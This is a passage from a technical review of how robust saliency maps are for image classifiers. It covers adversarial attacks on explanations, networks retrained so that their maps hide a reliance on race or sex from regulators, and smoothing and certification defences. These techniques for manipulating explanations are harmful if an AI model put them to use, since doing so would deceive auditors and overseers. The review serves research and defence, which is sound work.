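| Simple gradient | Convolutional | 0.27–0.33 | 0.29–0.45 | 0.29–0.38 |
| Grad-CAM++ | Convolutional | 0.23–0.53 | 0.39–0.54 | 0.35–0.42 |
| SmoothGrad | Convolutional | 0.62–0.84 | 0.76–0.90 | 0.64–0.93 |
| AttnLRP | Transformers | 0.71–0.95 | 0.96–1.00 | 0.53–0.92 |
| LibraGrad | Transformers | 0.28–0.59 | 0.29–0.59 | 0.27–0.39 |

Repetto and colleagues used different attribution methods on the two families, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the network from that of the method. Comparing only AttnLRP with the simple gradient would suggest that Transformers have much steadier maps, while comparing LibraGrad with SmoothGrad would suggest the reverse.

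The size of the differences also depends on the measure. Repetto and colleagues introduced one that tolerates small shifts. It blurs both maps over 3 × 3 pixels and rescales each to sum to one. The score is 1 minus a standard measure of the distance between the two resulting distributions. For ViT on the skin images, AttnLRP scores 0.87 and LibraGrad 0.84 on this measure, but 0.95 and 0.59 on structural similarity.

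A second test applied lower contrast, JPEG compression and speckle noise to whole test sets, without requiring predictions to stay the same. Lower contrast hardly affected accuracy on the skin images, but JPEG compression reduced it from 91 to 77 per cent for ResNet-50 and from 93 to 80 per cent for ViT. Some maps therefore changed along with the prediction.

JPEG compression also disturbed the AttnLRP maps of ViT more than the attack did: structural similarity was 0.76 after compression and 0.95 after the attack. The whole difference may arise because compression, unlike the attack, can change a pixel by more than two brightness levels. The attack may also have searched poorly, in which case AttnLRP would be less secure than it looks.

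### An early test with adversarial patches

The comparison with the best-matched networks is also one of the oldest, and it tested attacks on the prediction. In *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021) compared DeiT-small, a Vision Transformer, with a ResNet-50 of similar size and accuracy that they trained with the same recipe. They replaced one 16 × 16 patch of an image with noise, letting its pixels take any value, and optimised the patch over 10,000 steps to cause a misclassification. The attack succeeded on 61.5 per cent of images for DeiT-small and 30.6 per cent for ResNet-50.

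The patch attracted importance in DeiT's gradient maps but hardly changed ResNet's. It covers 0.51 per cent of the image. In maps for the correct class, it received 1.98 per cent of the total importance on DeiT-small, about four times its share of the image area, and 0.42 per cent on ResNet-50, slightly less than its share. The map's highest value lay inside the patch in 8.3 per cent of cases on DeiT-small and 0.17 per cent on ResNet-50. Most of the importance in DeiT's maps stayed on the object.

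Gu and colleagues also show rollout maps of DeiT in which attention moves to the patch. Rollout's stability under mild noise therefore doesn't extend to every perturbation.

These results are weak evidence about fragility, because a map should change when the prediction does. When the patch caused the error, DeiT's map gave the user at least a hint of where to look, while ResNet's map was steadier but did not show the cause.

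### The case for a ranking

The strongest evidence that Transformers are more fragile comes from the noise benchmark, where ResNet-50 had a better average score than ViT-B/16 for 10 of the 11 methods that work on both. But the result depends heavily on which Transformer is compared. PVT-v2 scored better than ResNet-50 for 4 of the 11 methods, and Grad-CAM's scores on the attention-based networks ranged from 0.18 to 1.94, while its score on ResNet-50 was 0.27, near the stable end of that range. The networks also range in size from about 9 to 88 million weights, and the benchmark paper states that its design cannot separate the effects of architecture and size.

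Training can affect the sensitivity of saliency maps as much as architecture does. When Mehrpanah and colleagues raised only the learning rate, the sensitivity of ResNet-50's gradient maps fell from 0.61 to 0.10, just below the 0.11 of the ordinarily trained ViT-B/16.

The data support narrower claims, such as that Grad-CAM++ is unreliable on ViT-B/16. To rank the two families by fragility, researchers would have to run an optimised attack on several networks from each family, all trained the same way. They would then have to report how much more the attack changed the maps than noise did, using only images that kept their predicted label.

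## Is the fault in the model, the explanation method or the measure?

When an attack changes a saliency map but not the label, the network may be processing the altered image differently, in which case an accurate map has to change. Alternatively, the attribution method may misrepresent a network that works much as before, or the similarity measure may give a low score to two maps that look alike to a viewer. The remedy depends on the cause, since retraining the network does not help if the attribution method is at fault, and neither the network nor the method needs fixing if the fault is in the measure.

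### The case against the model

Ghorbani and colleagues argue that if their attack changes the saliency map, the network itself is fragile; they do not conclude that attribution methods are broken. The simple gradient map measures how the class score responds to tiny changes in one particular image. The attack changes that image, and the gradient correctly measures the response at the new image too.

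In *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) make a similar argument about text classifiers. An attack on a map has to preserve the label, but an unchanged label is weak evidence that the network reached it in the same way. In a task with two classes, a model that reasoned at random would still keep its label half the time. Ordinary adversarial examples also show that a network can process two near-identical inputs in very different ways. An attacker who searches for inputs that change the map but keep the label should therefore expect to find some on which the network's reasoning has also changed.

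A map that looks absurd may still be accurate. Ju and colleagues trained a language model to answer multiple-choice questions about a passage, then deleted the questions. The model still gave its original answer in 64 per cent of cases. A faithful map for those answers would give the question little importance, although readers would expect it to matter. Similarly, a map that highlights the cloud above a truck might accurately describe a network that relies on the wrong features.

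Changes that look small to a person can also be large for the network. In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) added random noise of at most 0.05 to the pixel values of an image, and the network put about half of the noisy copies in a different class. With noise of up to 0.06, the share rose to 85 per cent.

However, the gradient may be correct without measuring what the user wants to know. In the two-pixel maximum, the map switches from one pixel to the other when the input changes from (0.51, 0.50) to (0.50, 0.51). Yet setting either pixel to zero, in either image, lowers the score by at most 0.01, so the network's reliance on the two pixels has hardly changed. A clinician wants to know which part of a scan the diagnosis depends on, and an accurate gradient at a single point may not show that.

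The defence also fits some attacks better than others. Integrated Gradients and LRP are meant to divide the whole score among the inputs, not to measure a local slope, and attackers can manipulate their maps too. Keeping only the predicted label fixed is a weak constraint, but Dombrowski and colleagues kept all thousand class probabilities nearly constant. If the network had started to use quite different evidence, some of those probabilities would probably have changed.

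### Same behaviour, different map

The case for blaming the explanation method would be stronger if the map changed while the network's behaviour stayed exactly the same. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues created these conditions in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*. They added a constant shift to the input images and cancelled it by adjusting the first layer's biases, the constants that its units add to their weighted sums. This changes the maps of some methods, as Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) note in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*.

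In an example with a linear score and two pixels, a shift adds 1 to the second pixel of every image, and a new bias subtracts 1 from the score.

| | Original | Shifted |
|---|---|---|
| Image | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 1.5) |
| Score function | $2x_1 + x_2$ | $2x_1 + x_2 - 1$ |
| Score | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Gradient | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |
| Gradient times input | (1.0, 0.5) | (1.0, 1.5) |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline (0, 0) | (1.0, 0.5) | (1.0, 1.5) |
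| Integrated Gradients, baseline shifted too | (1.0, 0.5) | (1.0, 0.5) |

Under gradient times input, the most important pixel switches from the first to the second. This happens entirely because the method treats zero as the natural starting point. A hidden change in how the network computes its score can't explain the switch, since the two networks give the same score for every matching pair of images.

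A defender of these methods can reply that the methods measure importance relative to a reference, which the shift moved. If black was (0, 0) before, it is (0, 1) afterwards, and a user who moves the baseline accordingly gets the old map back. The experiment therefore shows that the method contains an arbitrary choice, which the user has to make with care.

Passing this test is a poor guide to whether a method's maps withstand attacks on the image. The simple gradient passes, but small perturbations easily change its map. Integrated Gradients with a fixed baseline was the hardest to attack of the three methods that Ghorbani and colleagues tried, even though it fails the test.

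### Altered weights

Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, leave the images alone and retrain the network so that its maps mislead. Their example is a developer whose income classifier relies on race and sex. Instead of removing the bias, the developer trains the network a little further on

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{fool}}$$

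where the first term penalises classification errors and the second penalises maps that differ from what the developer wants a regulator to see. In their test, the LRP scores for race and sex all but vanished while the accuracy stayed essentially the same.

They did the same to three ImageNet networks, VGG19, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121. One version made the map highlight the border of every picture, wherever the object was. With Grad-CAM, this met their threshold for success on 82 to 97 per cent of 10,000 validation images, depending on the network. Another version swapped the maps for "African elephant" and "fire engine" in pictures that contained both. With LRP, the swap succeeded on about 95 per cent of test images for VGG19, about a third for ResNet-50 and none for DenseNet-121. Across all versions, the networks lost between 0.2 and 3.1 percentage points of accuracy.

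Heo and colleagues also tested whether the retraining had changed which pixels the network relied on, in which case the new maps might be right. They deleted pixels in the order given by a map and recorded how fast the probability of the class fell. On an altered DenseNet-121, the original network's map identified the important pixels about as well as it had on the original network. The altered network's own map did worse than a random order. The altered network evidently relied on much the same pixels as before, but its map highlighted different ones.

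Ju and colleagues object to deletion tests in general, because deleting features and watching the output is itself a kind of attribution method. They compared three methods on a sentiment classifier and could make any of them come out best by choosing whether to delete words, replace them or blank them out. The objection carries less weight against Heo and colleagues, who used a single procedure to compare two maps of the same network. A worse-than-chance result is also hard to attribute to the choice of procedure. However, their test covers only one network and one attribution method.

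Anders and colleagues explain why such manipulation is possible. Real images occupy only a thin surface within the space of all possible pixel values. If the space has $D$ dimensions and the surface has $d$, training fixes the slopes of the score in the $d$ directions along the surface but not in the other $D - d$ directions, because no real image lies there. They prove that for any classifier with bounded slopes and any target map, a second classifier exists that gives identical outputs on the surface and a gradient map close to the target. The second classifier keeps the original slopes along the surface, and its slopes match the target in every other direction. After rescaling, the squared error in each of the $d$ fixed directions is at most 1, so the mean squared error over all $D$ directions is at most $d/D$.

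In their example, a bank's classifier scores loan applicants as 0.9 × gender + 0.1 × income, with gender coded as 1 for men and −1 for women. The bank adds a third feature, taxes, which always equal 0.4 × income. It can then add 1,000 × (0.4 × income − taxes) to the score, which is zero for every applicant. The weights become 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1,000 for taxes. For a man with an income of 1, gradient times input now gives 0.9, 400.1 and −400. The total is still 1.0 and every decision is the same as before, but gender seems irrelevant.

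In tests on small images, Anders and colleagues trained networks whose saliency maps showed the number 42 regardless of the input. The maps had a structural similarity of about 0.8 to the target, and accuracy changed by about 0.2 per cent. A single altered network produced misleading maps under three methods: the simple gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients.

Even here the gradient is correct, because the bank's new classifier would give an enormous score to someone with an income who paid no tax. But no such applicant exists, so the map describes behaviour that never occurs. Anders and colleagues therefore propose removing the part of the map that points off the surface. In the bank example, both classifiers then get the same map, (0.90, 0.09, 0.03), and the discrimination is visible again. For images, one must first estimate the surface, which took about 48 hours on four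 graphics processors for CIFAR-10. Anders and colleagues expect this to be difficult and to need a lot of computation for ImageNet.

These experiments prove that good behaviour on real images doesn't guarantee a truthful map. They do not prove that the maps of an honestly trained network are false, or that a small change to an image would move them. This attack also requires control over training, whereas an adversarial perturbation requires control only over the image. The two may still be connected, because a perturbation can push an image off the surface of real images, into a region where training did not constrain the slopes. That would help to explain why attackers find so many different maps there, but Anders and colleagues did not test it.

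### The case against the measure

Suppose a map of 100 × 100 pixels shows a single bright vertical line, one pixel wide, and an attack moves the line one pixel to the right. A viewer would see the same line, but the 100 highest-scoring pixels before and after the attack have no positions in common, so the top-100 overlap drops from 1 to 0. The rank correlation falls to −0.01, as if the maps were unrelated.

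Something like this probably explains the low overlap that Ghorbani and colleagues found after random noise, which left the overall shape of the maps largely intact. Kamath, Mittal and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions*, go further and attribute the apparent fragility of maps to measures like this one. Their replacement counts a pixel as shared if it has a near neighbour in the other map. With $S_k$ for the top $k$ pixels of the original map, $T_k$ for those of the new one, and $N_w(S_k)$ for all positions within $w$ pixels of $S_k$, horizontally and vertically, the overlap becomes

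$$\frac{|N_w(S_k) \cap T_k|}{k}$$

For the shifted line and $w = 1$, the value is 1. They also average each map over small squares before computing rank correlation. With 3 × 3 pixel squares, the correlation for the line rises from −0.01 to about 0.66.

The next table gives their results for random noise on ImageNet images, with an ordinary ResNet-50.

| Attribution method | Top-k overlap | With a tolerance of 3 pixels |
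|---|---|---|
| Simple gradient | 0.38 | 0.79 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.29 | 0.76 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.26 | 0.71 |
| LRP | 0.10 | 0.25 |

The improvement looks large, but a tolerant measure also gives unrelated maps a high score. With a tolerance of 3 pixels, a match can fall anywhere in a 49-pixel square around each top pixel. If a map scatters 1,000 top pixels at random over a 227 × 227 image, these squares cover about 61 per cent of the image, so a second random map would score about 0.61. Without the tolerance it would score 0.02. If both maps scatter their top pixels over the same object, and the object fills a quarter of the image, the expected score is 0.98. The new measure therefore mostly shows whether a map stays on the object. That may be all some users need, but if both maps scattered their top pixels over a whole tumour, the measure would miss a shift from one side of the tumour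 to the other.

Kamath and colleagues also propose spreading out the top pixels by excluding the neighbours of every pixel already chosen. This raises the score for Integrated Gradients to 0.84. But spreading the pixels out makes their squares overlap less and cover more of the image, so the score for unrelated maps rises as well.

They asked people to compare maps of flower photographs before and after noise or an attack, and reported that 70 per cent of the answers agreed with the tolerant measure and 30 per cent with top-k overlap. An answer counted for top-k overlap only if the person preferred the original map. The 70 per cent therefore combines people who found the two maps identical with people who noticed a change but either found both maps related to the image or preferred the altered one.

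Top-k overlap doesn't always fall so easily. On the flower photographs, noise of up to 8 brightness levels left 82 per cent of the top 1,000 pixels of Integrated Gradients in place. Under an attack with the same budget, the examples that Kamath and colleagues show kept only 4 to 45 per cent. The measure was the same in both cases, so it can't explain the difference. Small shifts also can't explain how Dombrowski and colleagues made the map for an image of a dog look like the map for a cat.

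Kamath and colleagues tried to attack their own measure by putting it into the objective of the top-k attack. The new attack was weaker than the old one, even on the new measure. They conclude that such attacks need different ideas, although the result might also mean that maps are robust to larger shifts. The mass-centre attack already provides one such idea, because it can move the whole map much further than the few pixels the measure tolerates.

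### An attack that people cannot hear

Measures of the change to the input have a similar weakness. Kitłowski, Wiącek and Modrzejewski (2026) point out in *The Perceived Fragility of Explanations in Audio Models* that a cap on the change to each value of a recording is a poor guide to what a listener will notice. They report real manipulation, though the title might suggest that the fragility is only apparent.

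One study attacked Grad-CAM and LRP maps for three detectors of computer-generated songs, using 100 recordings. The maps cover a spectrogram, which plots sound by time and frequency. The attack exploits masking, in which a loud sound hides quieter ones. It lowers the similarity between the original and altered maps while penalising changes to the prediction and any part of the perturbation loud enough to exceed the masking threshold. On a standard audio quality scale that runs up to 4.5, the altered recordings had median scores between 3.8 and 4.4, compared with about 2.8 for an ordinary PGD attack on the map. Rock and electronic music was easier to attack than sparse classical recordings, because silence cannot mask a change.

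To compare attacks, they combine the cosine similarity $C$ of the two maps, the overlap $T$ of their top values, and the audio quality $Q$ on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$\Big(1 - \frac{C + T}{2}\Big)\,Q$$

The score is zero if the label changes, a safeguard that many image studies lack. But both $C$ and $T$ compare maps position by position. If a thin line moved by one step, both would be zero, and the attack would score as a complete success. The published heat maps are better evidence that the changes were real. They are averages over many recordings and look more diffuse after the attacks, and one-step shifts would hardly cause that. Kitłowski and colleagues give only rankings of the scores, so the typical size of the change is unclear.

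Neither family of networks was consistently harder to manipulate. The Audio Spectrogram Transformer was the easiest and SpecTTTra, which also uses attention, was the hardest, with the convolutional network in between.

### Can one test the method separately from the model?

Kiourti and colleagues try to remove the model's share of the blame by changing which images count as similar. An altered image $\tilde x$ has to lie close to the original, and its score for the predicted class $y$ must differ by no more than $\delta$. Their measure is the average distance between the maps over such images:

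$$\mathrm{OSR}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\tilde x}\,\lVert I(x) - I(\tilde x)\rVert_2, \qquad |S_y(x) - S_y(\tilde x)| \le \delta$$

Kiourti and colleagues generate the images with a separate neural network, which they train from scratch for each photograph. To test the measure, they compared well-trained networks with copies trained for only one or two passes through the data. On CIFAR-10, the well-trained network was 83.9 per cent accurate and the undertrained copy 56.9 per cent. An older measure, which compares the map of an image with those of nearby training images, ranked Integrated Gradients last on the well-trained network and fourth on the undertrained one. The new measure ranked the attribution methods in the same order on both. Kiourti and colleagues take this as a sign that it assesses the method rather than the network.

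The condition on the score is very loose in practice. They set $\delta$ to 5, which allows a probability of 0.99 to fall to 0.40 if the other scores stay the same. They deliberately chose a high value so that the limit is roughly the point at which the label would change. The constraint is therefore not much stronger than the one Ju and colleagues criticised. The published training formula also reverses the definition by penalising images whose score falls by less than $\delta$, although the images they show stayed within the limit.

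Ranking explanation methods in the same order across networks is weak evidence that the measure isolates the effect of the method. The formula compares raw scores, so a method whose scores are ten times smaller gets a result ten times better, whether the network is good or bad.

### When a map ought to change

A method that highlighted the centre of every image would be useless, but it would score perfectly on Kiourti and colleagues' measure and on any other measure of stability alone. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) makes the same point about Max-Sensitivity, the measure used in the noise tests on eight networks.

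Less extreme methods can have the same problem. Kiourti and colleagues also measured fidelity. They replaced random sets of pixels with a neutral value and calculated the correlation between the drop in output and the total score the map gave those pixels. SmoothGrad was the second most stable method but had the lowest fidelity. Integrated Gradients had higher fidelity, although it was among the least stable. *What Makes a Good Explanation* (2022) likewise warns that averaging maps over a region, as SmoothGrad does, can drastically reduce faithfulness.

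*On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* also shows that reducing a map's sensitivity in the right way can make it more faithful. When a model outputs the maximum of two pixels, a map that split the credit evenly between them would be more stable than the gradient and would better reflect how little either pixel matters alone.

A saliency map should change as much as the network's reliance on different parts of the image changes. If the object moves, the map should shift with it. If a perturbation makes the network recognise a truck by the cloud above it, the map should highlight the cloud, even though the label is still "truck".

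This suggests a way to tell whether the explanation method or the network is at fault in a particular attack. Suppose that covering the truck in the original image lowers the class score by 6 and covering the cloud lowers it by 0.5. If these figures are the same for the attacked image but the map has moved to the cloud, the method is at fault. If the figures have swapped, the map is right and the network now relies on the cloud. The deletion test of Heo and colleagues does much the same for networks with altered weights. The result can depend on how a region is covered, as Ju and colleagues found with words, so the test should use several kinds of covering, such as blurring, a flat grey and a patch of plausible background.

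## Can smoothing protect a map, and can the protection be proved?

Averaging a saliency map over many slightly altered copies of an image makes the map harder to manipulate. If the alterations are random noise, one can also prove that parts of the map will survive every change to the image up to a certain size. So far, these proofs cover only changes much smaller than the ones attackers make.

### SmoothGrad and β-smoothing

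SmoothGrad averages the gradient maps of $n$ copies of an image, each with fresh Gaussian noise:

$$\hat M(x) = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \nabla S_c(x+\epsilon_i), \qquad \epsilon_i \sim \mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

*White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (2021) reports that Smilkov and colleagues, who introduced the method in 2017, got sharper maps with a noise level $\sigma$ of 10 to 20 per cent of the range between the lowest and highest pixel values. Averaging cancels out random fluctuations in the gradient and keeps the main signal, as *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) explains, but it also makes the map a slightly less precise description of the network at that one image.

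β-smoothing, the defence that Dombrowski and colleagues proposed together with their attack, needs no noise. The network classifies the image as usual, but the software computes the map on a copy of the network in which softplus replaces every ReLU, with $\beta$ around 1. Attackers make the same substitution with a much higher $\beta$, but the defender chooses a low one because the bound on the curvature is proportional to it.

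The two methods are closely related. A single ReLU unit $g(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w\cdot x)$ has the gradient $w$ where $w\cdot x$ is positive and zero elsewhere. The average of this gradient over noise is $w$ times the share of noisy copies that land on the positive side. That share climbs smoothly from 0 to 1 as $w\cdot x$ increases, just as the slope of softplus does. Dombrowski and colleagues state that the two match exactly if the noise follows the logistic distribution, which has a bell shape similar to the Gaussian:

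$$\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon\sim p_\beta}\big[\nabla g(x-\epsilon)\big] = \nabla g_{\beta/\lVert w\rVert}(x), \qquad p_\beta(\epsilon) = \frac{\beta}{\big(e^{\beta\epsilon/2}+e^{-\beta\epsilon/2}\big)^2}$$

Here $g_\beta$ is the same unit with softplus in place of ReLU. β-smoothing then gives the map that SmoothGrad would give with infinitely many noisy copies. The standard deviation of the noise is about $1.8/\beta$, so a lower $\beta$ acts like stronger noise.

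The proof assumes that noise in the direction of $w$ has the same distribution as noise in a single pixel. This holds for Gaussian noise but not for logistic noise, so the equality is generally only approximate with more than one pixel. No theorem covers deeper networks, where Dombrowski and colleagues only observed that the two methods produce similar-looking maps.

In the two-pixel maximum, β-smoothing with $\beta = 1$ changes the maps at (0.51, 0.50) and (0.50, 0.51) from (1, 0) and (0, 1) to about (0.50, 0.50) each. The map is now stable, but it no longer gives the sensitivity of the original network, whose score depends only on the larger pixel. Even far from the crease, at (1, 0), the smoothed map is (0.73, 0.27), although raising the second pixel to 1 would not change the original score.

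A SmoothGrad map also explains a slightly different model from the network whose prediction it accompanies. Averaging the gradients over noisy copies of an image gives the gradient of the average score, so the map is the exact gradient map of a network that averages its score over those copies. *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* (2021) uses this equivalence. This mismatch may be why SmoothGrad combined high stability with the lowest fidelity in the tests by Kiourti and colleagues.

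Averaging doesn't repair an attribution method's other faults either. Kindermans and colleagues point out in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) that SmoothGrad inherits the underlying method's sensitivity to a constant shift of the input. Dombrowski and colleagues noticed that gradient maps at low $\beta$ resemble those of Guided Backpropagation, which could be a drawback because that method may barely distinguish between classes.

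### Attacks on smoothed maps

Dombrowski and colleagues first tested whether smoothing could undo an existing manipulation. They took images they had altered to produce a chosen target map, then recomputed the maps with lower and lower values of $\beta$. The recomputed maps correlated less with the target and more with the original map. This worked for all the attribution methods they considered. Increasing the noise in SmoothGrad, averaged over ten noisy copies, had the same effect.

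An attacker who knows about the smoothing can target the smoothed map. To test this, Dombrowski and colleagues ran 100 targeted attacks on each kind of map, with $\beta = 0.8$ for β-smoothing. β-smoothing made the attacked maps resemble their targets less for all six attribution methods, and SmoothGrad did the same for the two they tried it with (the simple gradient and LRP). The changes to the images were at least as visible as in attacks on unsmoothed maps. The two defences protected gradient maps about equally well, but β-smoothing needs only one forward and backward pass, while SmoothGrad needs one for each noisy copy of the image, typically 10 to 50.

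However, the attack on the β-smoothed simple gradient took 500 steps instead of 1,500, and each step was a quarter of the size. The final perturbations were no less visible than those for the unsmoothed maps, but a longer search might have brought the smoothed maps closer to their targets. Smoothing also helped with LRP, where the comparison is fairer because both searches used the same number and size of steps.

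Ajalloeian, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2022), in *On Smoothed Explanations*, found a more serious weakness. Smoothed maps resisted mainly additive attacks, which add a perturbation to the pixel values. Non-additive attacks change the image in other ways, such as bending or rotating it slightly. Ajalloeian and colleagues could still manipulate smoothed maps by combining the two kinds of attack. They also found that smoothed maps were better than the plain gradient in some settings and worse in others.

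### The randomized-smoothing radius

Tests like these can only show that particular attacks failed. A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within a stated budget can change a stated result.

Randomized smoothing, the usual way to obtain such proofs for saliency maps, began as a defence for classifiers. It makes many copies of an image, adds Gaussian noise to each, and returns the label that the classifier assigns most often. Suppose there are two labels and the classifier labels a share $p$ of the noisy copies "cat". An attacker who changes the image by $\delta$ shifts every noisy copy by $\delta$, which may move some of them out of the region that the classifier labels "cat".

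The proof finds the worst shape that this region could have. Of all regions that contain a share $p$ of the cloud, the one that loses most when the cloud moves has a flat boundary perpendicular to $\delta$. That boundary lies $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ standard deviations from the image, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. After the move, the share that still gets the label "cat" is at least

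$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\lVert\delta\rVert_2}{\sigma}\Big)$$

This exceeds one half, so "cat" keeps its majority, as long as $\lVert\delta\rVert_2$ is less than

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

For pixel values between 0 and 1, noise of $\sigma = 0.25$ and a 90 per cent majority give a radius of $0.25 \times \Phi^{-1}(0.9) = 0.25 \times 1.28 = 0.32$. With more than two labels, the radius is $\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$, where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the shares of the most frequent label and the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published this radius in 2019.

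The argument makes no assumption about the classifier, so it applies to convolutional networks, Transformers and any other model. In practice, one has to estimate $p$ from a limited number of noisy copies, so the guarantee holds only with high probability.

### From labels to top-k overlap

Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019), in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, carried this proof over to saliency maps. A pixel's score is a number rather than a label, but if it lies between 0 and 1, it can stand for a coin's probability of landing heads. The average score over all noisy copies, $\bar h_i(x)$, is then the overall probability of heads, and the bound for labels applies to it:

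$$\Big|\Phi^{-1}\big(\bar h_i(x+\delta)\big) - \Phi^{-1}\big(\bar h_i(x)\big)\Big| \le \frac{\lVert\delta\rVert_2}{\sigma}$$

An attacker who can change the image by at most $\rho$ can lower one pixel's score and raise another's by at most $\rho/\sigma$ each on the $\Phi^{-1}$ scale. If the two scores are at least $2\rho/\sigma$ apart on that scale, the lower-scoring pixel cannot overtake the higher-scoring one.

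A counting argument gives a guarantee for top-k overlap. Comparing the 80th pixel with the 120th is enough to certify that at least 80 of the 100 highest pixels stay in the top 100. If fewer than 80 stayed, at least 21 other pixels would enter, and at least one of them would come from below rank 120. But that pixel could not overtake any of the first 80, so all 80 would still be in the top 100, which is a contradiction. Suppose the 80th pixel has an average score of 0.60 and the 120th has 0.45. The gap on the $\Phi^{-1}$ scale is 0.38, so with noise of 0.2 the guarantee holds for perturbations of length up to 0.038.

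Levine and colleagues found that this gives no useful guarantee for ordinary SmoothGrad, partly because it needs so many samples. With 50 noisy copies of a 224 × 224 colour image, the margin of error that holds for all 150,528 averages at once, with 95 per cent confidence, is 0.395. Two pixels would need scores at least 0.79 apart, on a scale from 0 to 1, to be ranked with that confidence. Using 8,192 copies reduces the margin to 0.031, but even then the guarantees were negligible. For a version that averages squared gradients, the best certificate covered 0.023 per cent of the top pixels. A few extreme gradients probably set the scale and push all the other scores close to zero, since the bounds became useful when the top 1 per cent of values were clipped and low values were set to zero.

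Sparsified SmoothGrad sets the highest-scoring pixels of each noisy map to 1 and all the others to 0 before averaging. A pixel's final score is the share of noisy maps in which it is among the highest. On 64 ImageNet photographs and a ResNet-50, the method gave useful lower bounds on the overlap of the top 20 per cent of pixels for perturbations up to a length of 0.03. Changing one colour value of one pixel by 8 brightness levels produces a perturbation of about that length.

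Levine and colleagues also proved a looser guarantee for individual pixels. Suppose a pixel is among the top 1,000 in at least half of the noisy maps. The average scores sum to 1,000, so at most 2,000 pixels can have an average of 0.5 or more. The pixel is therefore certain to stay among roughly the top 2,000 if the perturbation is very small and the number of samples is very large.

The size of a certificate poorly predicted resistance to real attacks. On CIFAR-10, a relaxed form of Sparsified SmoothGrad was significantly harder to attack than ordinary SmoothGrad, but only about as hard as the squared version, whose certificates were practically worthless. The attacker searched for perturbations on a separately trained network with softplus activations, so a direct attack might have succeeded more often against any of the three methods.

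According to Levine and colleagues, Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola certify the gradient map of a ReLU network without smoothing. Their safe radius is the distance from the image to the network's nearest crease, which is 0.007 for the two-pixel maximum at (0.51, 0.50). The method applies only to locally linear networks, whereas smoothing works with any map whose scores have known limits.

### Certificates from Rényi divergence

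Liu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation via Rényi Differential Privacy*, looked for tighter bounds and for guarantees against other kinds of budget. They use Rényi divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The noisy copies of the original image follow one distribution, and those of the altered image follow another that overlaps it. Computing maps from the copies cannot increase the divergence. If the scores of a map sum to one, they can serve as the probabilities of picking each pixel at random, so the divergence between the two averaged maps is no larger than that between the distributions of noisy copies. Liu and colleagues then calculate how much divergence is needed to push a given share of pixels out of the top k.

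To make the map, they rank the pixels in each noisy map, replace every score with a fixed value for its rank, and average the results. They tested this on VGG-16 with photographs from VOC2007, a collection with outlines of the objects, using 50 noisy copies of each photograph and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The table gives the top-k overlap after an attack, next to the overlap their theory guarantees. The limit is the most the attack can change any pixel value.

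| Limit per pixel value | Overlap after the attack | Guaranteed overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.674 | 0.672 |
| 0.03 | 0.656 | 0.508 |
| 0.04 | 0.628 | 0.271 |

A limit of 0.03 is about 8 brightness levels, so the guarantee seems to cover the attacks that researchers use, but the published proof does not establish it for per-pixel limits. Liu and colleagues calculate the divergence for a change to a single pixel value. With independent noise, the divergences for separate values add up, so changing all $n$ values by the full amount produces $n$ times the divergence. The guarantee for Euclidean length relies on a standard result about Gaussian noise and does not have this problem.

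The overlaps measured after the attack are still useful. With 15 noisy copies, the new method kept 61 per cent of the top pixels and Sparsified SmoothGrad kept 48 per cent. With 30 copies, they kept 66 and 57 per cent. Liu and colleagues optimised their attack against the simple gradient map and then tested the smoothed maps on the same images, so these results do not show how the method would fare against an attacker who knows about it.

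*Certified $\ell_2$ Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (Wang and Kong, 2024) averages the map uniformly over a ball around the image instead of using Gaussian noise. Like the certificates for top-k overlap, its certificate gives one number for the whole map. A guarantee that 80 per cent of the highlighted pixels will stay, for example, would not identify those pixels, so a clinician examining one region of a scan could not tell whether the guarantee covers that region.

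### A certificate for every pixel

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, solve this by treating a saliency map as a segmentation, an image in which every pixel has a class, usually something like "road" or "car". They put a pixel in class 1 if its score is in the top K per cent of the map and in class 0 otherwise. They can then use an existing extension of randomized smoothing to segmentation models.

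The method computes the map for 100 noisy copies of the image and counts how often each pixel falls into each class. A pixel gets a label only if its more common class has a share above a threshold $\tau$, normally 0.75. All labelled pixels have the same radius, $R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau)$. For a noise level of $\sigma = 0.15$ and the normal threshold, the radius is 0.15 × 0.67, or 0.10.

| Label | Condition for the original image | Guarantee for every image within the radius |
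|---|---|---|
| 1 (important) | The pixel is in the top K per cent of more than 75 per cent of noisy maps | It is still in the top K per cent of most noisy maps |
| 0 (unimportant) | The pixel is outside the top K per cent of more than 75 per cent of noisy maps | It is still outside the top K per cent of most noisy maps |
| Abstain | Neither share exceeds 75 per cent | None |

These guarantees hold with 99.9 per cent confidence, whether or not the change to the image alters the prediction. They apply to what most noisy maps have in common, so the ordinary map of the image could still change.

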